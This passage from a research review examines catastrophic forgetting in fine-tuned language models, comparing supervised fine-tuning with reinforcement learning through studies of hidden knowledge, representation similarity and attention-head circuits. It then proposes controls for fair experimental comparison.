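Tang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model reads that answer and writes the final one. This closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. But the original model was never fine-tuned, so its success can't show whether the knowledge survives in the fine-tuned weights. A test of that would require the fine-tuned model to write the final answer itself, perhaps after reading a few examples of the old task.

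Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide much more direct evidence of hidden knowledge in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw A again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

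They explain the pattern with a simpler memory model, in which the internal representations of all facts share a component of strength α. Early in training, each old fact's representation moves by roughly

−α × (average error on the new facts).

The new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, so the errors push every representation towards that half. The answers in A lie in the other half and are outranked, although most still rank first within their own half. Later, the shared shift begins to interfere with the new facts too, because a normalisation layer keeps each representation at a fixed length, and a large shift leaves less of that length for what is specific to each fact. Training then reverses the shift, and A becomes readable again. The slow decline comes from accumulated changes to individual facts.

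Palit and colleagues eliminated the collapse in the small transformer by removing the shared shift. In a pretrained language model, they restored recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. These interventions show that the shift causes the loss of recall. A narrow answer format might have a similar effect, since all its examples push the model in the same direction, but the study tested facts and did not use reinforcement learning.

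*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also finds that SFT changes behaviour quickly and internal representations slowly. A short training run could therefore suppress an ability that a longer one would erase, so the meaning of a low score depends partly on how long the model was trained.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations, partly because a mismatch in format can lower a benchmark score even when the model hasn't lost the ability being tested. They compared how each model's representations of Wikipedia paragraphs were arranged. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

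The models wrote no answers in this test, so a grader's preference for one format can't explain the gap. A shared shift of the kind Palit and colleagues describe probably can't explain it either, because the similarity measure subtracts the average representation first. SFT seems to have changed how the paragraphs' representations relate to one another. This doesn't prove that the model lost knowledge, since a model can rearrange its representations and still read the same facts from them. On ParityMNIST, changes in internal activations predicted forgetting poorly.

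Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with either reinforcement learning or SFT. They then searched the starting model and each trained version for a "circuit", a set of attention heads sufficient to produce its answers to chemistry questions. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about half the total. The circuit after reinforcement learning contained 68% of those 297, and the one after SFT contained 52%.

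Chance would produce much of this overlap. The SFT circuit had about 265 of the model's roughly 576 heads, so a random set of that size would include 46% of the original circuit. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is 51%. SFT's overlap is only 6 points above chance. This could mean that SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely or that the search gives unstable results. Running the search several times on the starting model would help tell which.

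The comparison has other problems. The circuits are for chemistry, the subject of the new task, so changes in them provide little direct evidence about older abilities. According to the paper's methods, the reinforcement learning model was produced by training the SFT model further. If so, reinforcement learning may have repaired some of SFT's changes, but the experiment doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. It also covers only the attention heads of one language model.

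The closeness account does not easily explain why the reinforcement learning model kept more of its older abilities than the SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence from the starting model on the older tasks.

Neither study shows that internal changes cause forgetting, because both compare models that differ in many ways. A causal test would copy the original values of the altered heads back into the SFT model and check whether the old ability returns. It would also need to restore an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because undoing any part of the training might help.

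### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test would start SFT and reinforcement learning from the same model, tune each separately and compare how much knowledge is lost at the same gain. It should repeat each run with several random seeds. In Joshi and colleagues' GRPO runs with Llama 8B on MMLU, the gain varied far more between seeds than the drop did, so a single run could make the methods' gains look equal when they aren't.

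Both methods should use the same prompts, including the same share of hard ones, and answers of similar length and style. For Countdown, the SFT answers should contain about as much reasoning as the starting model normally writes. A second SFT run could use the same solutions reworded in the starting model's style. If that run causes much less forgetting than the first, style explains part of the gap between the methods.

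The retention tests should include each question in both written and multiple-choice form, and a second scorer should accept any correct answer regardless of format. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also separates format from knowledge by sorting facts before training according to how reliably the model recalls them under several prompts. Accuracy on known facts in the training data then measures how well the model learned the format, accuracy on unknown facts in that data measures how much new knowledge it gained, and accuracy on held-out facts measures how much it retained.

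Studies that try to recover lost abilities should apply the same method to the original model as a control. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026), which tries to undo forgetting by adjusting a model's final predictions, warns that such an adjustment can also improve the original model. Suppose training lowers a model's score from 70 to 50, and a better prompt then raises the trained model's score to 62 and the original model's to 76. The prompt has narrowed the gap between them from 20 points to 14, a recovery of 30%. Without the control, the recovery would appear to be 60%, because the trained model's 62 would be compared with the original model's earlier score of 70.

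*HyperRepair* (2026) notes that average scores can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so researchers should also report results question by question. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training has a drop of zero, even if it now gets 15 of the original 60 wrong and 15 others right.
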